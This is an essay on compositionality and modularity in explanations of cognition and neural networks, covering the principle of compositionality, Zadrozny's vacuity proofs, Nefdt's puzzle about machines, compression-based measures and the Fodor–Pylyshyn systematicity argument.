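# Compositionality in Explanations of Cognition and the Modular Structure of Neural Networks

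## What is explained, and what a part of a network could be

A compositional explanation derives a system's behaviour from descriptions of its parts and how they fit together. Cognitive scientists have long explained mental abilities this way. They divide an ability such as understanding a sentence into simpler ones, such as recognising words and working out who did what to whom, and show how these together produce the original ability. Researchers now attempt the same with artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognition, whose inner workings nobody designed in detail. These attempts draw on two ideas that people often confuse. Compositionality concerns how a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement, while modularity concerns whether a system divides into parts that work, or break down, fairly independently of one another.

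An explanation of cognition explains a cognitive capacity, which is something an organism or machine can do with information, such as recognising a face, adding numbers or following an unfamiliar sentence. A capacity is more than a record of performances. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) apply the linguists' distinction between competence and performance to machine learning. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is the behaviour that shows it unless noise, error or limited resources interfere. For example, a distracted toddler may fail to look for a hidden toy and still know that it exists.

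Explaining a capacity also differs from predicting what a system will do with it. A teacher may know which sums a pupil will get wrong without knowing how the pupil adds. The difference is even greater for a neural network, because anyone with a copy can "predict" its answer to any question perfectly by running it. An explanation must describe how the system produces its answer, and therefore which internal changes would lead to a different one.

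### Units, weights and directions

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by its connection's weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed rule to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. With that rule, a unit that receives 2 and 3 over connections with weights of 0.5 and 1 outputs 4. If the second weight is −1 instead, the total is −2 and the unit outputs 0.

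Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer, called activations, are the inputs to the next. A layer's activations form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which you can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. GPT-2 small, an old language model that researchers still favour for its modest size, has 12 layers, each with 768 numbers for every word or word fragment of the input.

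Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. A program compares the network's output with the desired output, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes, and repeats this many times. For a language model, the desired output is usually the next word in a large body of text. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, stress that the designers let the internal representations and processes emerge from this procedure. Researchers have to find any parts the network has after it is trained.

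Two designs come up repeatedly in the debate. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and compresses everything so far into a single vector, which it updates at each step. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a separate vector for every position in the text and processes the positions in parallel. Information moves between positions through attention. The network computes three vectors at each position, called a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more the second position's value contributes to the first position's vector. Each layer contains several of these attention mechanisms, called heads, which operate in parallel.

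The obvious candidates for the parts of a network are its weights, units (often called neurons), attention heads and layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a paper about the field that searches trained networks for mechanisms, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that neurons, heads and individual weights often don't match any meaningful role. One reason is that a network can spread a piece of information over several units. Suppose a layer has two units, one holding *a* + *b* and the other *a* − *b*. Neither unit holds *a* by itself, but half their sum equals *a*. So *a* lies along the direction in which both activations rise together, and *b* lies along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. A direction is a line through the space of activations, and several directions together span a subspace.

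Real networks show the same pattern. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of candidate parts, reports many cases in which a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) occupies a subspace that no set of neurons spans. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in the language model Llama, starts from the premise that the individual numbers in an activation vector often have no interpretation of their own.

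The choice of part affects what an experimenter concludes from an ablation, in which a part is removed or silenced to see how behaviour changes. Suppose the two-unit layer has *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, so its units hold 6 and 2. Setting the second unit to zero makes both digits come out as 3. Removing the shared direction instead makes *a* come out as 0 and leaves *b* at 2. An experimenter who silences only units will therefore conclude that the layer mixes the two digits inseparably, although silencing directions would reveal a separate part for each digit.

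### Four claims under one word

Researchers describe behaviour, representations, processing and explanations as "compositional", and evidence that one of these is compositional may not be evidence that the others are.

Compositionality in behaviour means that a system can handle new combinations of familiar elements. Russin and colleagues imagine a learner who knows the invented verbs "dax" and "flug" and the instruction "flug twice", and can then carry out "dax twice" without having encountered it.

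Applied to representations, compositionality means that the internal state for something complex combines the states for simpler things. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the simplest version with small vectors. If *dogs* has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* has [0.6, 1.8], then *dogs jump* has their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Addition alone is not enough, as they point out, because it gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector. The representation must also depend on how the parts are arranged, just as, under the semantic principle of compositionality, the meaning of an expression depends on its parts and how they combine.

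A claim about processing is a claim that the system solves subtasks separately and then combines the solutions. For instance, a system might find the birth year of a film's director by first retrieving the director and then the year. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) write such tasks as *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* maps the film to its director and *g* maps the director to the year.

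Finally, an explanation is compositional if it derives what the whole system does from a description of the parts and their arrangement. This is a claim about our theory of the system, and a theory can derive the system's behavior correctly while being wrong about how the system works internally. None of the four claims entails another without further premises, and the example of a very small machine shows why.

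### Three ways to add three digits

A system receives three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. It may use one table that lists the answer for every triple, which takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 entries. It may instead look up *a* + *b* in a table of 100 entries, then use a second table to add *c* to the result. Two digits have 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, so the second table needs 19 × 10 = 190 entries, for a total of 290. Or it may add *b* and *c* first and then *a*, which also takes 290 entries.

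The three adders agree on all thousand inputs, but they differ in why 4, 7 and 5 give 16. In the single-table adder, the whole explanation is that the entry for that triple is 16. In the adder that begins with *a* + *b*, 4 and 7 give 11, and 11 and 5 give 16. In the adder that begins with *b* + *c*, 7 and 5 give 12, and 4 and 12 give 16. The explanations also differ in what they imply about extending the system. To accept a *c* of 10, the single table needs 100 new entries, the adder that begins with *a* + *b* needs 19, and the adder that begins with *b* + *c* needs 20.

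Russin and colleagues retell a linguistic counterpart described by the philosopher Gareth Evans. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form a hundred sentences. A speaker might know a hundred separate rules, one for each sentence, or might know what the twenty words mean and how to join them. The sentences are the same in both cases, so a compositional analysis of the language does not by itself describe what happens in the speaker.

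The adders also show that some of the four claims can hold when others do not. The single-table adder files each answer under a label such as (4, 7, 5), a complex representation that contains three simpler ones, yet it solves no subtasks. The adder that begins with *a* + *b* does solve subtasks, but the 11 it passes on contains neither 4 nor 7 and could equally have come from 5 and 6. Separate processing also does not guarantee success with new combinations. If the entry for 4 and 7 is missing, that adder fails on every sum that begins with those digits. A theorist who wrongly believes that this adder begins with *b* + *c* can still derive all thousand outputs from that description.

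Researchers have considered the same alternatives for neural networks. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced their method for testing explanations with an imagined network that sums three digits. They hypothesized that it adds the first two before the third. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then compared hypotheses about how it did so by transplanting internal states from one calculation into another. The hypotheses included each possible order of addition and a sum formed all at once. They also note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps. A single unit with a weight of 1 on each of three inputs would also compute the sum, with no intermediate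 sum.

### The same gaps in trained networks

Examples from large language models are less tidy. Khandelwal and Pavlick studied a version of Llama 3 with 3 billion weights by translating its intermediate activations into the words they most resemble. When the task was to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared partway through the computation. When the task was to go from a film to its director's birth year, the model reached correct answers with no detectable trace of the director. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether an intermediate result was present (r² = 0.22). A missing trace is weaker evidence than a visible one, because the director could be present in a form that the translation misses. However, a second decoding method and direct interventions on the activations gave similar results.

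They also found that a model can do both steps correctly but fail to combine them. They tested Llama 3 models on four representative tasks and looked at the cases in which a model answered each step correctly. The smallest model, with 1 billion weights, still got the combined question wrong in 72 per cent of these cases, and the largest, with 405 billion, in 39 per cent.

Vegner and colleagues warn against inferring representations from behaviour or behaviour from representations. Experimenters once took success at matching pairs of shapes as proof that certain animals grasp the relations *same* and *different*, but further experiments showed that some of the animals were responding to the amount of variety in the display. A network can pass a badly designed test by a similar shortcut. Conversely, a network may have well-structured representations and still behave unsystematically because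 a later component uses them poorly. Inferring representations from behaviour requires a further premise, such as the one Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended in 1988, that only a system with structured representations could generalise as people do. Whether that premise is true is a substantive question, so researchers cannot simply assume it when they interpret a behavioural test.

Two networks can behave identically and still be organised differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was conventionally trained to produce that picture. Each unit's activity across the picture forms an image, so they could inspect unit by unit how each network builds the skull. The evolved network came close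 to handling each regularity in the picture once and keeping independent ones separate. The conventionally trained network split single regularities into redundant pieces and entangled those pieces with others. Networks that draw one picture are very different from language models, and the result does not establish that larger systems are disordered in the same way. But *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a reason to expect that they are, because it argues that tidy internal organisations are rare among all those that solve a given problem.

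A single network can switch from one kind of solution to another. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses networks that learn modular addition, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock. Such a network may at first fit individual question-answer pairs, like the single-table adder, and later produce the same answers using one general rule.

In one sense every network already has a compositional explanation, because its weights and the rules of its units determine every output. But a list of several billion weights would not show whether a network adds *a* and *b* first, or whether it forms any intermediate sum. A useful description must leave out most of that detail, and there are many ways to do so. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true decomposition, and suggest judging each one by how well it supports understanding, prediction and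 intervention for a given purpose. Correct predictions are not enough, since the theorist with the wrong order of addition also predicted every sum. We still need a standard for deciding whether a trained network has parts whose combination explains what it does.

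## The principle of compositionality and the need for meaningful parts

The oldest candidate for such a standard is the principle of compositionality, which comes from the study of meaning. In the usual version, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. The principle would explain why you can understand "The dentist photographed a purple canoe" the first time you hear it. You know the words and how English puts them together.

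The principle does not specify how the meanings of the parts combine. In the 14th century, John Buridan held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify, but such a sum, like a sum of word vectors, is the same however the terms are arranged. Modern definitions, which Pagin and Westerståhl survey in *Compositionality I*, instead use functions, which return exactly one output for any given inputs and can depend on their order.

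### The exact principle and a test for it

The exact version needs a set of expressions, some syntactic rules that build larger expressions from smaller ones, and a function *m* that assigns each expression its meaning. One rule might join *most* and *dog* into "most dogs", and another might join that phrase with *bark* to make "Most dogs bark". The meaning function *m* is compositional if, for each syntactic rule *R*, there is an operation *r* on meanings such that

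*m*(*R*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)) = *r*(*m*(*e*₁), …, *m*(*e*ₙ)).

To work out the meaning of whatever *R* builds, *r* uses only the meanings of the pieces, not the pieces themselves. The encyclopedia entry *Compositionality* (Nefdt and Potts, 2024) illustrates the consequence with "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten". If these two sentences have the same meaning, no later operation can treat them differently, even one that depends on which noun was the subject.

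The definition leads to a test: if you replace part of an expression with a synonym, the meaning of the whole must stay the same. Pagin and Westerståhl show that passing this test is equivalent to satisfying the equation, provided that every part of a meaningful expression also has a meaning. One direction of the proof is immediate, since synonyms give *r* the same inputs, so *r* returns the same output. For the other direction, suppose that a language passes the test. To construct *r*, we take any expressions that have the input meanings, join them with *R*, and let *r* return the meaning of the result. Because the language passes the test, other expressions with the same meanings would have given the same output.

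As a small example, Zadrozny compares two grammars for numerals in *From compositional to systematic semantics*. A numeral means the number it stands for, and leading zeros are allowed, so 7 and 07 are synonyms. The first grammar builds numerals by adding digits on the right, so 17 consists of the numeral 1 followed by the digit 7. The operation *r* multiplies the numeral's value by ten and adds the digit, which gives 10 × 1 + 7 = 17. Replacing 1 with its synonym 01 gives 017, which still means seventeen, and no other such replacement changes the meaning either.

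The second grammar builds a numeral by adding digits on the left, so 17 consists of the digit 1 placed before the numeral 7. If we replace 7 with its synonym 07, we get 107. The test fails for every possible operation *r* on numbers, because *r* would have to return both 17 and 107 from the inputs 1 and 7. (Zadrozny proves the narrower result that no polynomial works.) Yet the two grammars produce the same numerals with the same meanings, so whether the meanings of numerals are compositional depends on how we divide the numerals into parts.

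The idiom "kick the bucket" also fails the test, because *pail* and *bucket* are synonyms but "He kicked the pail" doesn't mean that he died. As Westerståhl observes, someone who knows what *kick* and *the bucket* mean but has never met the idiom can't compute its meaning. We could treat the whole phrase as one long word, which would leave no parts to replace. This works less well for "pull strings", an idiom discussed by Nefdt and Potts that means to use one's influence. People also say "pull legal strings", where *legal* seems to modify one part of the idiom's meaning, so the phrase can't be a single indivisible word.

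A language can also pass the test too easily. Pagin and Westerståhl note that if no two expressions have the same meaning, the language is automatically compositional, because there are no synonyms to exchange. This is a serious problem for applying the definition directly to a neural network. A layer's activations may consist of hundreds of numbers, and two different inputs will rarely produce exactly the same ones. If we count activation vectors as meanings, almost any network passes, including one that has memorised every answer separately.

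### Can every language be made compositional?

We can repair the second grammar of numerals by including the number of digits in a numeral's meaning, so that 7 means (7, 1) and 07 means (7, 2). Placing a digit *d* before a numeral with value *v* and length *k* then gives the value *d* × 10ᵏ + *v* and the length *k* + 1. The conflict disappears because placing 1 before 7 gives seventeen, while placing it before 07 gives one hundred and seven. Alternatively, we can leave the meanings alone and switch to the first grammar.

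Szabo (2008) describes proofs that both repairs work in general. Theo Janssen proved that we can make nearly any assignment of meanings compositional by replacing the syntactic rules, and Zadrozny proved that we can do it by replacing the meanings. Zadrozny concluded that the standard definition is "formally vacuous". If every language satisfies the principle after a suitable repair, then we appear to learn nothing about a language by calling it compositional.

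His construction gives each expression a new meaning in the form of a list of cases. Take the word *high*, which has its ordinary meaning in "high wall" but not in "high seas", the open ocean. One entry in its list returns the old meaning of *high*. Another entry, for *wall*, returns the new meaning of "high wall", and a third, for *seas*, returns the new meaning of "high seas". To combine two expressions, you look up the second in the list that belongs to the first. In symbols, the new meaning function *μ* satisfies two equations for all expressions *s* and *t*:

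*μ*(*s t*) = *μ*(*s*)(*μ*(*t*)) and *μ*(*s*)(*s*) = *m*(*s*).

The first equation makes *μ* compositional, and the second lets us recover the old meaning of every expression. An expression may combine with itself, so a list may have to contain itself. Zadrozny therefore uses a version of set theory that allows this.

The construction works whatever the old meanings were. In a later chapter, *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny remarks that we could even assign meanings to the letters of the alphabet and make the normal meaning of every sentence a function of them. Requiring the new meanings to be computable doesn't rule this out, because they are computable whenever the old ones are. The trouble is that a list of cases is mathematically as much a function as a general rule is, so it makes no difference whether one rule covers *high wall*, *high building* and *high fence*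 or each phrase has its own entry.

In one of two replies published in 1998, Kazmi and Pelletier objected that Zadrozny's lists are not the meanings that anyone had set out to explain. They compared his construction with a trick in which every expression means itself. That assignment is also compositional, and we can recover the old meanings by looking up each expression in the original semantics, but it does not explain what the words mean. This account of their argument comes from their opponents, Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. Lappin and Zadrozny answer that the trick destroys all synonymy, while the lists need not. They prove that a version of the construction gives identical lists to any two expressions that can replace each other everywhere without changing the meaning.

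Westerståhl (1998) gave the other reply in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*. His criticism, which Kracht (2009) also reports, is that Zadrozny changes the underlying semantics. Expressions that were synonyms under the old meanings may not be synonyms under the new ones, just as 7 and 07 stopped being synonyms when we recorded their lengths. Lappin and Zadrozny accept this but consider it unavoidable, because no compositional assignment can give the same meaning to two expressions that can't replace each other in every context.

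They concede the most important point, which is that the original meanings are not compositional under the second grammar. The numerals 7 and 07 stand for the same number but produce different numbers when we put a 1 in front of them, and no theorem about other meanings can change that. Whether a given assignment of meanings is compositional for a given grammar is a substantive question, and the answer is often no. Zadrozny's theorem shows only that there is always *some* compositional assignment from which we can recover the original.

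The principle therefore has content once an independent constraint limits the repairs. We can restrict the meanings, for example by insisting that numerals mean only numbers. We can restrict the syntax, if we have other reasons to think that speakers divide numerals in a particular way. Or we can restrict the operations that combine meanings, as Zadrozny proposes. If only polynomials are allowed, the first grammar of numerals still satisfies the principle, the second still does not, and his lists of cases are ruled out.

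Some repairs are justified because we have independent reasons to believe in the meanings they introduce. If the meaning of a sentence were its truth or falsity, "Anna believes that Paris is in France" would have to stay true when we replaced "Paris is in France" with any other true sentence, including one that Anna has never considered. Gottlob Frege responded by giving sentences in such positions a different kind of meaning, the thought they express, and he had other reasons to believe in meanings of that kind. Likewise, a network that reads numerals from right to left might keep track of how many digits it has read. If we can find that count among its activations, adding length to the meanings is a discovery about the network and not just a way to make the equation come out right.

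If we can choose the parts and operations after seeing the results, we can always find a choice that makes a trained network count as compositional. The claim that a network adds *a* and *b* before adding *c* is informative because it specifies, before the experiment, an internal state that carries *a* + *b* and an operation that adds *c* to it.

### Nefdt's puzzle about machines

In *A Puzzle Concerning Compositionality in Machines* (*Minds and Machines*, 2020), the philosopher Ryan Nefdt argued that researchers cannot say what the meaningful parts of a neural network are, and so cannot say whether it is compositional in the sense that interests linguists.

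Nefdt separates three properties that a system might have. It has process compositionality if it works out the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts. It has state compositionality if we can divide the finished product into meaningful parts, whatever procedure produced it. He compares this with a completed jigsaw, which you can take apart without knowing the order in which someone assembled it. Outcome compositionality concerns only the system's inputs and outputs. A translation program that replaces "kicked the bucket" with "died" produces a compositional sentence without needing access to the meaning of either phrase.

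State compositionality can occur without process compositionality, as Nefdt shows with an example adapted from Szabó. A child has learned that "Rain is falling" fits the same occasions as "It is raining", and also understands "This is an apple", but doesn't understand "This apple is falling". "Rain is falling" is state-compositional because it has meaningful parts, but the child doesn't use those parts to understand it. The opposite can happen when a learner of English describes walking to a literal drawing board as going "back to the drawing board". The learner has built the phrase up word by word, but listeners will take it to mean starting again.

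The argument relies on two principles. According to the Meaningful Parts Principle, the meanings of parts can determine the meaning of a whole only if the whole has meaningful parts. For Nefdt, a meaningful part is one that plays a significant role in the meaning of the whole, which excludes the *it* in "It is raining". According to the Knowable Parts Principle, we must be able to identify an expression's meaningful parts to know what the whole expression means. Process compositionality requires both principles. State compositionality requires the first and a weaker form of the second, since any division into meaningful parts is enough, even one the system didn't use.

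According to Nefdt, we have no way to satisfy these requirements for deep networks. Their designers know the architecture and the mathematical functions involved, but not which pieces of the input, or of the activations passed from layer to layer, play a significant role in the result. Behavioural tests can only establish outcome compositionality, which implies neither of the other two. Nefdt allows that a network may well follow compositional rules, but says we can't tell whether it does.

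The Meaningful Parts Principle is hard to reject because the definition of compositionality already assumes it. How easily a network can satisfy it depends on what may count as a part. Nefdt writes mostly about units and the weights between them, and finds no stable meanings there. But a layer can have meaningful directions even when none of its units has a meaning, as in the layer whose two units held *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*.

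The Knowable Parts Principle is much less secure. Nefdt's own example seems to contradict it, since the child knows what "Rain is falling" means without using its parts. Fluent speakers also understand sentences they couldn't divide into constituents. The principle is more plausible as a condition on the theorist, who needs to identify the parts before claiming that a system uses them. Read that way, it limits what we can justifiably say about a network but doesn't constrain what the network does.

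Nefdt's case for opacity also relies on how networks learn. He argues that training keeps reassigning the weights, which makes it hard to pin down a stable meaning for any part, and that stopping the process to look inside wouldn't reveal the path to the final state. This fairly describes a network during training, but researchers usually study trained networks, whose weights stay fixed while they process a sentence. Researchers can run such a network on the same sentence repeatedly and change one activation at a time. Nefdt's remaining premise, that behaviour alone can't reveal the process, is sound, as the three adders with identical outputs showed.

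As a partial solution, Nefdt suggests training several different networks on the same data and looking for structure that they all share, much as physicists look for quantities that stay the same when they redescribe a system. Researchers could combine this with ablation, though he warns that some damaged networks recover after a little more training, which obscures what the removed part did. Shared structure would be good evidence of a common solution, but its absence would prove little, because two networks might add the same three digits in different orders, each using its own meaningful parts.

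Later work has answered the puzzle for some tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick found an intermediate result with a recognisable meaning, the English opposite of a word, partway through Llama's computation of the Spanish opposite. Pîslar and colleagues went further by transplanting internal states between calculations, which can show whether a state plays the role that a hypothesis assigns to it. Nefdt himself had become more optimistic by 2024, when he and Christopher Potts wrote that large language models apparently reach process-compositional analyses in at least some cases, although their entry cites no experiment for this.

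In these experiments, researchers guessed what the parts might be, such as an English word or the sum of two digits, and then looked for them. This is a reasonable way to meet Nefdt's demand when someone has a good guess, but nobody has one for much of what a language model does.

### Measuring compositionality by compression

Another approach is to choose the parts that give the shortest description of the data. Zadrozny did this in the later chapter to remedy the emptiness he had found in the standard definition. He considered 1,000 two-word sentences made from 10 verbs and 100 nouns, each listed with its meaning. All had ordinary meanings except "kick bucket", which meant *die*. The full list took 18,000 symbols. A procedure that groups words whenever this shortens the description reduced it to a grammar of fewer than 300 symbols, not counting the program needed to interpret it. In that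 grammar, one rule covers the combinations of nine verbs with 99 nouns, and the idiom has its own rule. Zadrozny proposed that a compositional semantics is the simplest semantics that satisfies the principle. A list of cases would still satisfy the principle, but there would usually be a shorter semantics that also does.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, apply a similar idea to representations, including the activations of a neural network. Their measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity.

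Let *Z* be a table of activation vectors, one for each input. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for a compositional *Z* has a particular form. It first describes each vector with a short sequence of symbols, which they call a sentence, although it belongs to no human language. A function *f* then turns each sentence into a vector, and some extra bits correct whatever *f* gets wrong. If *W* stands for all the sentences, the compositionality of *Z* is

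*C*(*Z*) = *K*(*Z*) / *K*(*Z* | *W*),

where *K*(*Z* | *W*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *Z* when it already has the sentences. The numerator counts the bits for everything, including the sentences and the language they belong to. The denominator counts only the bits for *f* and the corrections. A high score means that the sentences carry most of the information and a simple function does the rest.

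Suppose, for illustration, that the sentences and their language take 900 bits, *f* takes 80 and the corrections take 20. The score is 1,000 / 100 = 10. If *f* had to be a lookup table of 880 bits, the score would fall to 1,800 / 900 = 2. For 10 words and three-word sentences, an arbitrary table like the one in the single-table adder needs 1,000 entries, one vector per sentence. If each word instead contributes the same segment to the sentence's vector wherever it occurs, *f* needs only 10 word vectors and a short instruction to join them. In general, with *V* words and sentences of length *M*, the table needs *V*ᴹ entries and the joining function needs *V* word vectors.

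The measure avoids the triviality problem by penalizing arbitrary functions. Any function may serve as *f*, including one of Zadrozny's lists, but a long list lowers the score. Compositionality also becomes a matter of degree, so a few idioms lower a language's score slightly but leave it largely compositional. A representation that is the same for every input also scores low, despite its very simple *f*, because it expresses nothing. One that varies smoothly scores low because discrete symbols can't capture it without many corrections.

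In one test, Elmoznino and colleagues measured the compositionality of languages that artificial agents had invented. A speaker and a listener learned to communicate about objects with attributes similar to colour and shape. The number of objects determines the numerator. Picking out one of 64 equally likely objects takes six yes-or-no answers, so the numerator for 64 objects would be 64 × 6 = 384 bits. To estimate the denominator, the researchers trained a network to predict each object from the speaker's sentence and added up the bits needed to correct its predictions as it learned. For agents trained in the ordinary way, the sentences did not reduce the number of bits needed, so the score was 1, the lowest possible. These agents communicated, but their sentences resembled arbitrary labels. Other agents went through iterated learning, in which the researchers periodically reset them and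 first trained each new generation on the previous generation's sentences. Their languages scored higher, as we would expect if repeated relearning favours languages with simple rules.

A score of 1 needs some caution, because the predicting network gives only an upper limit on the true complexity, and a better predictor might have found a pattern that this one missed. Still, the score is easier to interpret than topological similarity, a rival measure of whether similar sentences have similar representations. When the researchers compared five human languages, topological similarity was near zero for most of them and −0.2 for Japanese, while all five were about equally compositional by the researchers' own measure. The second finding is weak evidence about the languages themselves, because it depends on machine-translated captions and on the assumption that the languages are equally expressive.

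In both of these tests the researchers already had the sentences. Computing the full measure *C*(*Z*) would require finding them by searching over every possible language and function, and no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated *C*(*Z*) only for artificial representations they had generated themselves, for which they already knew the sentences and the function. They sketched a way to estimate it for real networks but left this for later work. The measure therefore gives a definition of the parts Nefdt was looking for, but not yet a practical way to find them.

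Even a perfect estimate would describe only the representation, not the process that produced it. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that a modular *f*, one built from a few reusable pieces, is shorter and so raises the score. But *f* belongs to the shortest description of the activations, and the network may have computed them differently. In Nefdt's terms, a high score is evidence of state compositionality. It doesn't show that the network has modules, or that it combines the symbols in *W* when it runs.

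Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, propose a different measure, which compares the best description of a whole with the best descriptions of its parts. In their example, one part of a program needs a routine for multiplying matrices and another needs a routine for the length of a vector. The shortest code for both parts together may define the second routine in terms of the first. The compositional structure that the combination adds is the amount of new information needed to describe the shared routines, given the routines of each part. This amount can change if we divide the program at a different point. Elmoznino and colleagues conjecture that the natural division maximizes the total across all levels, but they leave open how to find it.

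## The argument from systematicity and the replies from neural networks

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made a much-debated argument that thoughts must have meaningful parts, as sentences do. They inferred this from behaviour, specifically from patterns in what people can think, without taking any internal measurements. They were arguing against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They defended the older view, which they called Classical, that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a conventional computer.

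The argument starts from the premise that human thought is productive and systematic, and that this needs explaining. The proposed explanation is that complex mental representations contain simpler ones as constituents, and that mental processes depend on how the constituents are arranged. A neural network without such constituents can't explain productivity and systematicity, while one that has them is only one way of building a Classical machine. *Systematicity redux*, a later defence of the claim that thought is systematic, presents this as a dilemma for connectionism.

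### How systematic is thought?

Productivity is the capacity to understand or produce an unbounded number of new combinations from finite means. Nobody understands more than a finite number of sentences, so calling the capacity unbounded is an idealisation. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend this idealisation by noting that people often do better with more time, stronger motivation, or pencil and paper. This suggests that the limits come from memory and attention rather than from the speaker's knowledge of the language.

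David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, rejected the idealisation because people struggle with even moderately nested sentences, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that other nested sentences are easy, such as "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and that the hard cases show only that we can't process some nested structures.

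They also thought that a network could not be productive even in principle. A Turing machine, an idealised computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape, and you can give it more tape without changing its program. Adding units to a network changes its connections, which makes it a different machine. Language models have weakened this contrast. A transformer can write out an intermediate result and read it back as input without changing its weights, so its text is a kind of tape. The text has a maximum length, but every real computer also has finite memory.

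Since opponents could reject the idealisation, Fodor and Pylyshyn rested their case on systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a huge phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps in their grammar, though they do in their vocabulary, because you can learn "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer".

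If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then thought must be systematic as well. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animal thought is systematic too. A counterexample would be an animal that could learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but never one in which the triangle is larger. They expected such cases to be rare and to have special explanations, such as an inborn response to the shape of a predator.

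It is unclear how far systematicity extends. Someone who understands "the committee postponed the vote" may be unable to say what thought "the vote postponed the committee" expresses. Robert Cummins and his colleagues also pointed out that people are systematic about things other than language. If you can imagine a cup to the left of a book, you can imagine the book to the left of the cup. A sentence-like representation would explain this, but so would a map-like one in which the two objects change places. We therefore can't infer the form of the representations from the fact that an ability is systematic. Still, the argument requires only that many abilities come in groups of related abilities, and the abilities to understand simple sentences clearly do.

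### Constituents, labels and number codes

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate their explanation with two machines that infer A from "A and B", written A&B. The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The same rule lets it infer "(A or B or C)" from "(A or B or C)&(D or E or F)", however complicated the two halves are. The connectionist machine has one node for A&B and another for A, and activity in the first excites the second.

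A diagram of the connectionist machine may label the first node "A&B", but activity would spread the same way under any label. On the Classical tape, by contrast, the A in A&B is a physical part of the expression, and the rule copies it. Connectionists often spread a node's activity over many units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that this doesn't supply the missing structure, because the parts of the resulting representation need not mean anything by themselves. Nefdt's Meaningful Parts Principle similarly requires parts to have meaning.

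A connectionist machine of this kind learns the link from A&B to A because the two nodes have been active together, and it needs separate experience to learn the link from C&D to C. In a system with constituents, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same pieces in the same kind of arrangement, so whatever can build one can build the other. Each piece must also contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. The idiom "kicked the bucket" violates this condition, so knowing it doesn't help someone understand "kicked over the bucket".

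Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that the constituents of a symbol structure must correspond to physical structure in the brain, and that this structure must cause the behaviour. The philosopher Tim van Gelder replied that physically containing the parts, which he called concatenative compositionality, is only one way to be compositional. Another is functional compositionality, which requires only reliable, general procedures that can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole.

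Codes of the kind invented by the logician Kurt Gödel are functionally compositional, although they don't contain symbols for their constituents. Let John be 1, *loves* be 2 and Mary be 3, and use these numbers as powers of the first three primes. "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. No part of the numeral 2,250 stands for John, but you can recover every word and its position by factorising the number. If functional compositionality is enough for systematic thought, then a network doesn't need anything that resembles symbols on a tape.

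### Accommodating systematicity and explaining it

Constituents alone don't guarantee systematicity. Suppose a grammar builds each sentence from a subject, "loves" and an object, but allows only "John" as the subject and only "Mary" as the object. Its sentences have constituents, and a Classical machine could process them by their structure. Yet the grammar can produce "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". To rule out such grammars, we have to add the assumption that the same names can fill both positions.

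The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa concluded that the Classical theory accommodates systematicity but doesn't explain it. He compared it with Ptolemy's account of why Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could reproduce this only by adding an assumption that tied the two planets' motions to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system, it follows from the planets' orbits lying inside the Earth's. Aizawa argued that both the Classical theory and connectionism resemble Ptolemy's account, because each needs an extra assumption chosen to produce the right result.

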